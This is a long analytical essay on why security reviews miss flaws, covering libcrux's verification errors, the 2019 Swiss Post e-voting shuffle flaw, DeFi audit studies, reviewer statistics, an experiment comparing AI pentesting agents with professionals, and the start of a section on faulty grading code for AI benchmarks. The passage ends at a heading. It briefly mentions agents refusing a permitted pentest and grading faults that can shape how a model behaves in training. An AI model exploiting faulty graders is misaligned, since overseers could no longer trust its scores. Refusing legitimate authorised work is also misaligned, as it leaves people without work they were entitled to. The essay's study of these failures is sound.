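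The program that users ran added the right number, but the specification was wrong. The developers' settings told the proof checker to accept this part of the proof without checking it. Symbolic Software argues that even complete proofs would only have shown that the code matched the wrong definition. But nobody can prove that correct code matches a wrong specification, so for this error it seems more likely that the attempt would have failed and led someone to the mistake.

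The same specification also left out a step in encryption. ML-KEM converts some of its data into another form to speed up multiplication, and has to convert the result back before adding anything to it. The specification omitted the conversion back, so it added values in two different forms. Here too the program was correct, as was the programmer's plain-English comment.

In the third example, the error was in a supporting statement in the proof, not in the specification. A routine reads 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, but the statement claimed that each would fit in one bit and so could only be 0 or 1. Symbolic Software thinks a developer copied the statement from the one-bit version of the routine and forgot to change it. The developer was replacing an unchecked assumption in the proof with a proper argument at the time.

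A proof checker should reject such a claim immediately, but Cryspen's default settings skipped the modules that took longest to check, including this one. Symbolic Software found nothing in the public code that ever turned the check on. Meanwhile, the project's status table listed the module as fully verified.

The fourth error Kobeissi reports is a false assumption. Some versions of libcrux use AVX2, a set of Intel instructions that process several numbers at once. The proof checker can't examine the processor, so the developers write a description of what the instructions do, which the checker assumes is true. In the proofs for ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures, Kobeissi found that the description of multiplication was wrong, which made the proofs unsound. Running the checker again wouldn't reveal this kind of error, so someone has to compare the description with what the processor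 actually does.

The rules Certora proved for Balancer were true of the code but too weak to prevent the theft, whereas these specifications and assumptions were wrong.

### The developers' reply

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, answered the first criticisms on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He agrees that a verified library can have bugs and that its guarantees cover only the verified modules. He argues that these guarantees are still very useful, because reviewers can concentrate on the much smaller part that has no proofs.

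His best evidence is HACL*, which he also helped to develop. It has about 245,000 lines of verified F* code, from which a compiler generates 135,000 lines for other programs to use. Another 1,800 lines of supporting code have no proofs. In nine years of use, from 2017 to 2026, the developers twice found errors in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the supporting code, for instance in how it handled byte order on unusual computers, but Bhargavan doesn't say how many.

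If that is right, a little over 1% of the code that users ran produced most of the known bugs. The count is the developers' own, but it is still impressive because other projects also review and test HACL* before using it. But it also suggests that the unverified part of a verified library needs an unusually careful audit, and that need is easier to overlook when a company advertises the whole library as verified.

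Bhargavan also wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux. Symbolic Software published the three ML-KEM errors the same day. Whether these errors contradict him depends on what "verified code" includes. The code that users ran was correct in all three places, so an attacker could not have exploited the errors, and they are hardly vulnerabilities. But people choose verified software for the evidence as well as the code. Here some of the evidence was false and some had never been checked, and the status table did not show either problem.

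He added that any change to the code must pass verification again before the developers accept it, which is hard to reconcile with a check that was off by default. The two accounts could both be accurate if the automatic process ran every time but counted the skipped proofs as passed. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post that sides firmly with Kobeissi, reports that 58.4% of ML-KEM's deployed code has checked proofs.

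Bhargavan also defends libcrux as young software. Its version numbers are still below 0.1, and he advises developers to talk to Cryspen before relying on it. This defence is less persuasive because Signal was already using libcrux to protect people's messages.

The two sides have also argued about how to report flaws. Symbolic Software (2026) says that one unverified routine made libcrux produce wrong results on some processors, and that the only public notice was an entry in a Rust vulnerability database that most developers never check. It also says that Cryspen blocked its account, closed its proposed fixes and later adopted them. Bhargavan asked reviewers to be constructive and patient, and said that Cryspen was clarifying its policy on security notices. According to flyingpenguin, he later told The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories".

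### Interests on both sides

Cryspen sells high-assurance software and services, so it gains when customers trust formal verification. Kobeissi works for Symbolic Software, which sells cryptographic audits, and a customer who distrusts proofs may well hire an auditor. Anyone can at least check the rounding error with a calculator, which also shows that Symbolic Software exaggerated the error's extent.

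The criticism also changed considerably. Kobeissi first submitted the paper on 5 February 2026, and its sixteenth revision is dated 25 June. A note on the current version calls it a "major rewrite" that brought the total to thirteen flaws, eleven of them new discoveries. Bhargavan was therefore answering a much narrower set of complaints. Symbolic Software's publications give other totals. *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (March 2026) gives eleven, and *The Verification Facade* (April 2026) gives sixteen, across six of the company's projects.

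Symbolic Software and Cryspen disagree less on the principle than the tone suggests. Symbolic Software says it still considers formal verification valuable, and Bhargavan announced that Cryspen would rewrite its documentation to be more precise. Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic code and found the same types of failure. The projects differed in how well each documented the boundary of its verification and whether it ran its proofs automatically. A second paper by Kobeissi, *Verification Facade* (2026), describes the remaining danger as verification that "covers less than it appears to cover".

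Some of these errors would have been easy to find. Bhargavan says Cryspen tests its code against standard sets of inputs with known answers. Running the specification on the same kind of inputs would probably have exposed the rounding error immediately, since expanding zero should give zero. He also says Cryspen is experimenting with specifications written in Rust, which developers could run and test like any other program.

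## The Swiss Post voting system, 2019: a four-week penetration test

The reviewers of libsodium, OpenSSL and libcrux worked mainly from the code, but in February and March 2019 Swiss Post, the national postal service, invited the public to attack its new internet voting system while it was running. More than 3,000 people signed up, and none of them reported breaking in. During the same weeks, three researchers who had not signed up read the source code and found that someone who controlled one of the system's servers could change votes and still produce a proof that the count was correct.

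### What the system had to guarantee

Swiss cantons have run trials of internet voting since 2004. Swiss Post's software, sVote, came from Scytl, a company in Barcelona. Basel-Stadt, Fribourg, Neuchâtel and Thurgau had used an earlier version since 2016.

That version had to provide individual verifiability, which lets voters check that the system has recorded their choices correctly. Each voter receives a sheet by post with a secret code for every possible answer. After voting online, the voter compares the codes on the screen with those on the sheet. If malicious software on the voter's computer changes a yes to a no, the wrong code should appear.

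Haines, Lewis and colleagues explain in *How not to prove your election outcome* that this was enough to offer the system to up to half of the voters. To offer it to all voters, Swiss Post also had to protect the count by meeting a stricter standard called complete verifiability. This standard requires that auditors be able to detect manipulation as long as at least one server-side component is honest, so the designers could not assume that the people running the servers were trustworthy.

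Keeping votes secret makes this difficult. Before anyone decrypts the votes, several servers in turn shuffle them and change their encryption, so that nobody can connect a decrypted vote to a voter. But this also hides any substitution, because the votes look different when they leave a server. Each server therefore has to prove that it has passed on the same votes in a different order, using a zero-knowledge proof, the technique Zcash uses for payments.

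### Earlier reviews and certification

The law required an independent body to examine the system and specialists to check its cryptographic protocol. In *Review of Electronic Voting Protocols, Models and Proofs*, Basin and Capkun (2017) first identified five ways in which Swiss Post and Scytl's documents fell short of the official requirements. After a substantial revision, they concluded that the proofs conformed. In June 2017, KPMG (2017) certified the protection of the voting infrastructure against intruders. Both reviews came well before Swiss Post put forward the new version in 2018, so they may have covered only the earlier one.

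Scytl had also written a formal security proof for the new version. On 22 February 2019, three days before the public test, Scytl (2019) announced that its protocols had "successfully passed the scrutiny of 3rd party cryptographic experts". It was responding to online criticism of the code, most of which it attributed to misunderstandings. Some critics were discussing unofficial copies of the code, which Scytl said could not be trusted.

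Swiss Post called the published code "certified", but Haines and colleagues describe the system as still applying for certification, so it is unclear how far certification of the new version had progressed.

### The rules and results of the test

The Swiss authorities called the exercise a public intrusion test. The Federal Chancellery, the government office that authorises internet voting, set out the rules in *Vote électronique*. The test had to be open to people anywhere in the world and last at least four weeks, the length of a ballot. It ran from 25 February to 24 March. Participants attacked a copy of the planned live system, identical except that Swiss Post had turned off a feature that blocks suspicious internet addresses.

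Swiss Post offered between 100 and 50,000 Swiss francs for a useful report, up to 150,000 francs in total. The top prize was for a way to manipulate votes without detection, according to PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system*. The federal government and the cantons contributed 250,000 francs to the cost. SCRT, the security firm that registered the participants and assessed their reports, received 100,000 francs of this.

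Participants were not allowed to flood the system with traffic or to attack the cantons, the printers of the code sheets or Swiss Post's other services. Attacks on voters' own devices and attempts to trick people with fake messages earned no reward. The Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* explains that flooding would have disrupted the test without revealing anything new, and that a public test can't realistically simulate the mistakes people make when deceived.

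The Federal Chancellery's final report, *Vote électronique* (2019), records 3,186 registrations from 137 countries, but only 1,090 people or teams logged in, and 822 collected voting cards for the test. Eighty people sent in 173 reports. SCRT confirmed 16 of them as breaches of good security practice, and Swiss Post paid 2,000 francs in total for those 16. Nobody was known to have entered the infrastructure, manipulated a vote or discovered how someone had voted.

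Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) described "around 3,200 international IT experts" making targeted attacks for four weeks. The Chancellery's figures don't support that description, since most of those who registered never logged in, and the Chancellery assumed that some participants were interested citizens, not experts. Swiss Post also said that attempts to overload the system had failed, but the rules prohibited such attempts, so their failure is weak evidence that the system could withstand a serious one.

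### A flaw in the proof of an honest shuffle

The law also required Swiss Post to publish the source code, which it did on 7 February. The terms of access barred people from publishing a flaw until 45 days after their last communication with the owners about it. Even someone who reported a flaw on the day the code appeared would have had to wait until 24 March, the last day of the test. Critics objected that the law gave everyone a right to study the code and publish the results.

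Lewis, Pereira and Teague used one of the unofficial copies for *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (2019) and asked researchers with official access to confirm that the copy was authentic. They published their first finding on 12 March, 18 days after Scytl dismissed such copies.

To prove that it had shuffled correctly, a server first had to commit to certain values, fixing them without revealing them, and then answer questions about them. The answers are convincing only if the server can't change the values after receiving the questions.

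sVote used cryptographic commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. They had a trapdoor, a secret number that would let anyone who knew it replace the contents without breaking the seal. The method is safe if nobody knows that number, but each server set up its own commitments with a procedure that also produced the number. A dishonest server could keep the number instead of deleting it, change votes and still supply a proof that passed every check. The auditors could not tell whether a server had done this, because nothing showed how it had set up its commitments.

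Lewis and colleagues published example proofs that passed verification even though the votes had changed. One form of the attack they described required information that an attacker might get from voters' computers. The other needed no such information but depended on how the authorities had set up the election. The standard fix is to set up the envelopes with a public calculation that leaves nobody with the secret, and to have the auditors repeat it. The researchers understood that Swiss Post and Scytl had adopted such a method, but they had not seen the new code.

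Scytl's formal proof had missed the problem because it assumed the shuffle was sound. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof itself contained an error, so the case closely resembles libcrux, where the false assumption was about Intel's instructions.

According to Haines and colleagues, Scytl later said that the program already contained code for a safe set-up. The program did not use that code, and as far as the researchers know, none of the official auditors noticed. The specification described the unsafe procedure too, so reviewers had to check whether the specification itself was safe, not just whether the code matched it.

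Lewis and colleagues found no sign that anyone had introduced the flaw deliberately. They thought it was consistent with well-intentioned programmers not fully understanding a complicated method, but noted that a saboteur would also want the flaw to look like an accident.

### Two more flaws, one in the system already in use

The same researchers soon reported a second flaw. Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system* reports that the flaw also affected the checks on the count but did not allow arbitrary changes to votes. Haines and colleagues found that a dishonest server could use it to turn valid votes into nonsense while its proof of correct decryption still passed.

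The third flaw affected individual verifiability and was in the version that the four cantons had been using. Malicious software on a voter's computer could send a meaningless vote and still get the right codes back, so the voter would believe that an invalid vote had counted.

Both flaws came from the same mistake. The prover has to answer a question that it can't predict, which the program calculates from what the prover has already fixed. sVote left part of the statement out of this calculation, so a dishonest prover could prepare the answer first and then choose a statement to match. Scytl's security proof described a decryption proof that appears to be correct, but the specification and the program used a different one. As with zkSecurity's copy of the Zcash circuit, a good argument about one version is weak evidence about another.

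Nobody is known to have exploited these flaws. On 29 March the Federal Chancellery (2019) said it had no indication that they had led to manipulated votes in earlier ballots, and its August report added that nobody had reported an attack using them. Swiss Post ruled out past manipulation, because the third flaw would have produced invalid votes that show up when officials decrypt the ballot box. That reasoning seems right for this flaw, but it can't rule out manipulation through others, and experts the Chancellery later commissioned found further vulnerabilities in the same version.

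Haines and colleagues also report that one of the flaws was in Scytl software that the Australian state of New South Wales was using in an election at the time. That code was not open to public review, and they think the problem would probably have gone unnoticed there without the Swiss publication.

### Why the testers did not find them

A penetration test examines a system as its operators have set it up, so it can find problems that are not visible in the source code, such as a badly configured server. The Swiss testers started outside the system, however, and would have had to take over one of the shuffling servers before they could exploit the shuffle flaw. None of them managed to, so they never tested what a dishonest server could do.

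Swiss Post made a similar point in its defence in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified*, saying that an attacker would have needed control of its secured infrastructure and help from several insiders with specialist knowledge. This explains the clean test result, but it is a poor reason to dismiss the flaw, because complete verifiability was supposed to protect the vote's result from those insiders. The Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) agrees that the flaw did not help anyone break in, but concludes that the system failed to meet the legal requirements.

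The organisers could have tested the promise more directly by giving participants control of a shuffling server and asking them to change a vote without the auditors noticing. The Chancellery's final report treats the source-code findings as outside the test because nobody had demonstrated them by attacking the test system. It also calls them the most valuable reports and recommends considering rewards for such findings in future.

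The testers' position does less to explain why they missed the third flaw. Exploiting it required only a malicious program on a voter's computer, and hundreds of participants had a computer and a voting card. Breaking into other voters' devices earned no reward, but the Chancellery had said Swiss Post would pay for defeating individual verifiability without the voter noticing. A participant who understood the flaw could probably have demonstrated it within the rules.

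Most participants would not have understood it, however. They needed to know how zero-knowledge proofs fail, and then to recognise a missing ingredient in a large and confusing program. As at Zcash, ordinary use of the software gave no sign of the flaw. (Testers also differ greatly in what they find, as the next section describes.)

But the skill needed to find the shuffle flaw was not so rare that it easily excuses the official reviewers for missing it. Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern each found the flaw independently of Lewis and colleagues, making three separate discoveries within about five weeks of the code's release. Lewis and colleagues had examined only one part of the system, and Haines and colleagues later described their team as small and new to the code.

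Someone may also have found the shuffle flaw earlier. Swiss Post said the error "was already identified in 2017" and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Scytl (2019) disputed this two days after the flaw became public. If Swiss Post was right, an earlier reviewer deserves some credit, and the failure was in the repair and whatever checks followed it.

The Chancellery first announced that testers had found the flaw during the public test. In its final report, it said the researchers had worked outside the test, which matches their own account. The test may still have helped them indirectly, since the Chancellery suspects that the publicity encouraged more people to study the code. Swiss Post's headline was "Ballot box not hacked", although the Chancellery had said beforehand that the test did not aim to prove that the system was impossible to hack.

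### A different kind of review

Swiss Post withdrew its system from the national vote on 19 May 2019, and in July it gave up the older version altogether. Geneva had stopped running the only other Swiss system in June, so nobody in Switzerland could vote online.

In the Federal Chancellery's *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020), the federal government and the cantons acknowledged that their control and certification processes had missed the flaws and "were not effective enough". The computer scientists, cryptographers and political scientists they had consulted for much of 2020 attached little importance to certification. These experts preferred examinations by people with the right expertise, including cryptographers who would also read the source code, and wanted the federal government or an independent committee to commission the examinations. They also wanted reviewers to consider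 the system as a whole, so that no part of it fell outside every reviewer's scope.

The experts proposed replacing the four-week test with a permanent bug bounty that would also pay for reports of errors in the code and documentation. They opposed requiring non-disclosure agreements for access to the code. Swiss Post has published all the core components since 2021 and runs a bounty with no end date.

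The government also hired some of its critics as independent experts. In October 2021 an analysis by three of them, Teague, Pereira and Haines, led Swiss Post to a high-severity flaw. The system had not properly checked the signature on the key used to encrypt votes, which could have allowed attacks on individual verifiability.

Swiss Post also continued the public tests. The latest, in July 2026, lasted just under three weeks and produced 85 reports, of which Swiss Post (2026) confirmed six. It paid about 38,000 francs, 19 times as much as in 2019, and enabled 20 selected testers to examine the system in greater detail. Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026) lists one of the six findings as high severity and one as medium.

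## How often audits miss flaws: surveys and experiments

Euler, Balancer and Nomad are well known because they were exploited. When an audit catches every serious flaw, there is no theft to report, so a list of famous failures can't show how often audits fail. Calculating a miss rate also requires knowing how many flaws the code contained, which nobody knows for real programs. Some researchers have tried to get around this by comparing protocols that bought audits with protocols that didn't. Others have had many people search the same system and counted what each person found.

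### Protocols with and without audits

Landsman and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 audit reports and records of more than 300 breaches, and linked them to 4,108 protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025. About 46% of the protocols had hired an auditor before launch, and 4% suffered a breach within six months of launching.

In the simplest comparison, protocols with an audit had about 36% higher odds of a breach than protocols without one. Riskier protocols buy more audits, so this doesn't mean that audits make protocols less safe. Lending protocols, for example, were more likely than others to hire an auditor and had about four times the odds of a breach.

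Suppose, for example, that an audit halves any protocol's risk of a breach. Of 1,000 complicated protocols, 800 buy an audit, which cuts their risk from 10% to 5%. Of 1,000 simple protocols, 200 buy one, which cuts their risk from 2% to 1%. The 1,000 protocols with audits will suffer about 42 breaches and the 1,000 without will suffer about 36, so audits will look harmful even though they halved the risk.

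The 36% figure already accounts for features the researchers could measure, such as lending and the amount of money deposited. They couldn't measure how hard the code was to get right, so they tried two further corrections. In one, they compared each audited protocol with a similar unaudited one. The difference shrank to 16% higher odds, which could easily be chance, since the margin of error runs from 18% lower odds to 62% higher.

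The other correction used an FBI announcement from August 2022, which urged investors to check whether a protocol had been audited. Protocols governed by their token holders' votes then became about 11 percentage points more likely to buy an audit. If the announcement affected breaches only through these extra audits, any later difference in breaches could be attributed to them. The resulting estimate was far too imprecise to support a conclusion either way.

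The study therefore did not detect a benefit from having at least one audit, but this does not show that audits do nothing. Only about 200 of the protocols suffered a breach, so a moderate benefit would be hard to detect. The measure also treats all audits alike, so Euler would count as audited whether or not anyone had read the function that the thief exploited.

### Do leading firms do better?

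Landsman and colleagues conclude that audits by leading firms do go with fewer breaches, but their tables support this less firmly than their summary suggests. Before any correction, clients of leading firms had about 45% higher odds of a breach than protocols without an audit, presumably for the reason given earlier. After a standard correction for the fact that protocols choose whether to buy audits, there was no clear difference between leading firms and the rest.

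The benefit appeared only in estimates that relied on outside circumstances, as the FBI estimate did. One used the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The researchers reasoned that developers with public code repositories could now check more of their own work, and these developers did become 17 percentage points less likely to hire a leading firm. The other estimate, for just 192 protocols, used differences in how blockchain communities govern themselves. Both linked leading firms to fewer breaches, and the results were too strong to be chance if the method's assumptions hold. (The coefficients, -1.71 and -1.54, are on a statistical scale that doesn't translate directly into percentages.)

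The ChatGPT estimate assumes that ChatGPT affected breaches only by changing which auditors people hired, which is hard to believe. The same study found that developers submitted much less code on days when ChatGPT was down, so they were probably using it to write their programs. That could have made the programs safer or less safe, regardless of who audited them. Attackers could also have used ChatGPT to study public code.

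The text also says that hiring a leading firm reduced the size of losses in the ChatGPT estimate, but the margin of error for that result in the table includes zero. The estimate for 192 protocols did show smaller losses with a leading firm.

The study counts a firm as "leading" if it had one of the three largest market shares at the time, which measures popularity rather than skill. The six leading firms are CertiK, PeckShield, Hacken, Quantstamp, SlowMist and Halborn. OpenZeppelin and Trail of Bits are not among them, so the study presumably puts both in its "bottom tier". Few people in the industry would rank them there, so a client choosing an auditor should be careful about relying on this result.

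### The measured effect of bounties

Landsman and colleagues studied bug bounties using nearly 100,000 monthly observations. Protocols with a bounty had a breach risk 0.4 percentage points lower than similar protocols without one. When they compared each protocol with itself before and after it started a bounty, the reduction was 1.7 points. Breaches are rare, so these would be large effects, and neither is likely to be due to chance.

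However, the timing of bounties makes them look more effective than they are. Nearly 80% of the breaches happened within six months of launch, and protocols mostly start bounties after launch, when part of that period has already passed. A breach also makes a protocol 15 to 20 percentage points more likely to start a bounty within six months. So the time before a bounty would tend to have more breaches than the time after it, even if the bounty had no effect.

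The researchers again tried to correct for this using the ChatGPT release, and estimated a reduction of 28 percentage points. Only 4% of protocols suffered a breach in their first six months, so a typical protocol's risk can't fall that far. The calculation also assumes that ChatGPT affected breaches only through bounties, which contradicts the earlier calculation's assumption that it did so only through the choice of auditor.

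More direct evidence comes from web browsers. *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, examined the bounties that Google paid for flaws in Chrome and those that Mozilla paid for flaws in Firefox. The cost of both programmes compared well with that of hiring full-time security researchers. Chrome's programme uncovered more flaws than Firefox's for almost the same money, so the design of a bounty seems to matter as well as its budget. This is good evidence that bounties find real flaws at a reasonable price, but it is much less certain how many thefts they prevent.

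### Thefts that have little to do with code

Many thefts don't depend on a flaw in a contract. Someone may steal a private key (the secret number that authorises payments from an account) or trick an employee into approving a payment. In 218 thefts that Rekt documented between January 2022 and March 2026, stolen keys, phishing and other deception accounted for about half of the $7.76 billion lost. Over the same period, 22 audit firms published 23,818 findings, and hardly any concerned these dangers. Auditors usually can't tell from a contract where its owner keeps the keys.

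This gives customers a reason to worry about more than the code, and it makes audits look less effective in any study that counts all thefts together. If faulty code caused half of all thefts, and audits prevented half of those, the total would fall by only a quarter.

Losses are also a poor measure because a few thefts account for most of the money. The eight largest of the 218 thefts account for just over half of it, and the twenty largest for 71%. A comparison of average losses can therefore depend on whether one or two of the protocols hit by the largest thefts happened to have been audited.

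### What auditors had said about flaws that were later exploited

Feng, Hitsch and colleagues (2023), in *DeFi Auditing*, read the reports of projects that attackers had robbed despite an audit. They began with 181 attacks between April 2018 and April 2022, and found 43 projects that had been through an audit before the attack. They then checked what each report said about the flaw that the attackers exploited:

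- In 7 cases, the auditors had mentioned the flaw.
- In 11 cases, they had looked for that kind of flaw and not found it.
- In 25 cases, the report did not mention it.

The 11 are the clearest misses. The 25 are harder to judge because some of those flaws may have been in code that the auditors never agreed to read, as at Cetus, or that the developers changed after the audit, as at Nomad. In other cases, the auditors may not have thought of the danger.

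Of the seven projects whose auditors had mentioned the flaw, three did nothing about it and one fixed only part of it. Two fixed it, though presumably not well enough, and Feng and colleagues could not tell what the last one did. At least four of the seven clients therefore left a reported flaw at least partly in place, and a better audit would have helped them only if it had also persuaded them to act.

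Every project in this group suffered an attack, so 7 out of 43, or 16%, is not the share of serious flaws that auditors detect. If auditors found a thousand other flaws and the developers repaired them all, none of those would appear in the count. The figures are still useful for seeing how an audit fails.

The same problem affects the share of hacked projects that were never audited, a statistic that companies selling audits have an interest in publishing. Feng and colleagues count 140 exploited flaws in projects without an audit and 43 in projects with one. (They give the total as 189, but the two counts add up to 183.) An auditor could truthfully advertise that 77% of exploited flaws were in unaudited projects.

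That figure means very little without knowing what share of all projects had no audit. If that share was also 77%, audits made no visible difference. In Landsman and colleagues' sample it was 54%. The two numbers shouldn't be combined, because the studies cover different years and different projects. Combining them would suggest that unaudited projects were nearly three times as likely to be hacked, yet a simple comparison within Landsman and colleagues' sample shows that audited projects were hacked more often. A buyer who sees such a statistic should at least ask what share of all projects were unaudited, and remember that riskier projects buy more audits.

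### Flaws that automated tools could not find

People have to notice the flaws that automated tools can't find. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Exploitable Bugs in Smart Contracts*, measured how common such flaws are. They took 341 serious flaws from 113 contests on Code4rena, a website where anyone can review a project's code for a share of a prize. They added 44 from real attacks and bounty reports in the first half of 2022, then compared both sets with what 37 published detection methods could find.

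About 80% of the flaws were beyond all of the methods, and the share was the same in both sets. Most tools check general rules that apply to any program, such as whether a number can overflow, but have no rules for what a particular business is supposed to do. Someone would have to add the rule that no Euler user should be able to give away the collateral that secures a loan.

These tools probably performed worse in reality, because Zhang and colleagues assumed that a tool finds every flaw of the type it was designed for. Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues tested that assumption in *Smart Contract and DeFi Security* (2023) by running five tools on contracts from 127 real attacks. In 32 of the attacks, at least one tool was supposed to detect the type of flaw involved, but the tools found the flaw in only 11. All 11 involved reentrancy, a well-known error in which outside code can call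 a contract again before the contract has finished updating its records.

Chaliasos and colleagues suggest that tools which need human input, such as a list of rules the program must obey, might have prevented 47 of the attacks. This is the total number of attacks that exploited missing checks or faulty logic, so the tools could have prevented all of them only if someone had written the right rule every time. Euler's developers had written the right rule in their documentation but didn't test it.

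Developers can run the tools before an audit and fix the flaws they find, so those flaws never appear in a contest or a theft. Neither study therefore shows that the tools are useless. In a survey of 49 developers and auditors, Chaliasos and colleagues found that just over half of the auditors considered tools helpful for audits, while 38% did not.

The 80% figure is also an outdated limit on what machines can do. It describes tools that mostly follow fixed rules, while current AI models can read a project's documentation and reason about what its developers intended. Hornby used a general-purpose model to find the missing constraint at Zcash, a flaw that depended on the purpose of the code.

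### How much one reviewer finds

In Code4rena contests, many people review the same code separately, so the results show how often they notice the same flaws. Zhang and colleagues found that about 54% of the flaws that tools cannot detect were each reported by only one reviewer, and another 20% by two. The figures were almost the same for flaws that tools should be able to detect, which might seem easier to find.

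More than half of these serious flaws had only one finder, so the contest would have missed each of them if that person had not taken part. There were probably others that nobody reported. Ecologists have a similar problem when they survey a forest. If they see most species only once, there are probably many more that they haven't seen at all. A common rule of thumb estimates the number unseen by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. For every 100 flaws found in the contests, 54 had one finder and 20 had two, which gives 54² / (2 × 20), or about 73 flaws that everyone missed.

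This is a rough estimate, and the contest rules may have inflated it. Code4rena pays less for a flaw when several people report it, which encourages reviewers to look where others won't. The contests also lasted only three to seven days. But even if the true figure were half the estimate, a contest with many reviewers would still have missed about a quarter of the serious flaws.

The flaws that fewest people notice may also do the most harm later. Zhang and colleagues found that 75% of the price-manipulation flaws, which let an attacker briefly distort the price that a protocol relies on, were reported by only one reviewer. These made up 6% of the contest flaws that tools could not detect, but 34% of such flaws from real attacks and bounties. Errors in financial calculations showed the reverse pattern, making up 27% in the contests and 9% in the real cases. This is what we would expect if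 reviewers remove the easier flaws and miss the harder ones, which thieves then exploit. However, the numbers are small, with 16 price flaws in the contests and 12 in the real cases. Thieves may also prefer price flaws because they pay well.

Contests can't show how many flaws everyone missed, but an experiment can give a better estimate by using a program with known flaws. The Berkeley dissertation describes one in which 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application by hand. The application had seven known flaws of three common types, and no developer found them all. The developers found few overall, and some found far more than others.

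Neither experience nor education predicted who would do well, and clients have little else to judge reviewers by. The people who reported more real flaws also reported more false ones, so some of the apparent difference in skill may have been a difference in willingness to report anything suspicious. The experiment, published in 2013, used one small program with seven ordinary web flaws. Its numbers may not apply to a specialist firm reviewing a smart contract today, though finding familiar types of flaws in a small program is a fairly easy test.

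### Ten professionals and an AI system

A more recent experiment, described in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, used a much larger target. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) paid ten professionals $2,000 each to penetration-test a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and asked each to spend at least ten hours on it.

Together the professionals found 49 different flaws that the researchers could confirm. The two most productive found 13 each, just over a quarter of the total, and the least productive found three. Most of the testers found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were found by only one or two people. A university that had hired any one of them would have received a list of genuine flaws, at least one of them critical, but would have missed most of the 49.

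The size of the network explains some of this, since two people can't find the same flaw if they examine different machines. Ten hours is also short for such a large system. The time people spent actively working did not predict how well they did.

The researchers gave the same task to several AI agents, including two versions of ARTEMIS, a system they had built to coordinate a team of agents. In ten hours, the better version submitted 11 findings, nine of them valid. It came second among all participants on a score that rewarded difficult and severe findings. The other version also submitted 11, but only about six were valid. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings.

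The software around a model made a large difference to its results. With OpenAI's GPT-5, ARTEMIS did better than half of the professionals. The same model did better than only two of them when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, which stopped after less than 20 minutes. Two other agents refused the task, but their underlying models did not refuse when run in ARTEMIS. A poor result from an AI reviewer may therefore be due more to its set-up than to the model's ability.

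These results come from models released by 2025, and current models are much stronger. The results are therefore better read as a minimum for what AI testers can find than as a fair comparison with people now. Each version of ARTEMIS also had only one recorded attempt, so luck could have affected the ranking.

### How many reviewers would be enough?

If one reviewer misses most flaws, an obvious answer is to hire more. To estimate how many it might take, suppose a program has seven flaws, as the one in the Berkeley experiment did, and each reviewer has a one in three chance of finding each flaw. Suppose also that the reviewers' chances are independent, so one reviewer missing a flaw doesn't make the next more likely to miss it.

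One reviewer has a 2/3 chance of missing a particular flaw. The chance that two reviewers both miss it is 2/3 × 2/3, and the chance that *n* reviewers all miss it is (2/3)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. To find all seven flaws, they have to do this seven times, so the chance is (1 − (2/3)ⁿ)⁷.

| Reviewers | Chance that all of them miss a particular flaw | Chance that they find all seven |
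|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 30% | 9% |
| 5 | 13% | 37% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 88% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 94.7% |
| 13 | 0.5% | 96.5% |

It takes 13 reviewers to have a 95% chance of finding all seven flaws. Five reviewers would probably find any given flaw, but they would probably miss at least one of the seven. Few clients would pay for 13 separate reviews, and even 13 is an optimistic estimate.

But some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose each reviewer has a 38% chance of finding each of six flaws, slightly higher than before, and only a 5% chance of finding the seventh. The average is still one in three, but 13 reviewers now have only a 48% chance of finding all seven, almost entirely because of the hard one. Reaching 95% would take 59 reviewers. An average detection rate can therefore make a group of reviewers look much more reliable than it is, and the contest results suggest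 that hard flaws are common.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers make unrelated mistakes, but they learn from the same past incidents, read the same documentation and often leave out the same parts of the code, as Balancer's reviewers did in 2022. Zhang and colleagues mention an error in the lending protocol Compound that went undetected through nine rounds of auditing and formal verification before it led to losses of more than $80 million. If there is a 10% chance that all the reviewers share an assumption that hides one of the flaws, the chance of finding every flaw is at most 90%, however many reviewers there are.

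Repeated AI reviews make this problem worse in one way, because 13 runs of the same model with the same instructions are much less independent than 13 people from different firms. Running an AI reviewer 13 times is affordable, since Lin and colleagues put the cost of some versions of ARTEMIS at $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. More runs can still help, because a model doesn't find the same flaws every time, as happened with Claude Opus 4.8 at Zcash. But they will not help much with a flaw that the model consistently misses.

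Varying the review method is probably better than adding similar reviewers. In another part of the Berkeley research, people reviewed nine versions of the same web application by hand, and an automated tool attacked those versions from outside. The two methods were complementary. Telling reviewers what to look for can also help, since many developers who miss a common flaw find it once someone tells them it is there. A client could ask one reviewer to examine the whole program, another to try to break a specific rule, and a third to check only the parts the others left out.

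## Grading code for AI models that was checked and still faulty

AI companies have their grading code reviewed too, and the reviewers miss faults in it. The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In 2024 OpenAI had three software developers check each task for faulty grading. In 2026 it found that at least 82 of the 500 were still faulty.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing finished models. Most of the public evidence about faulty grading comes from benchmarks because companies keep most of the grading code they use in training private. Both kinds of grading code score a model's work, but a fault in a benchmark only misstates what the model can do, while a fault in training can change how the model behaves.

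### False passes and false failures

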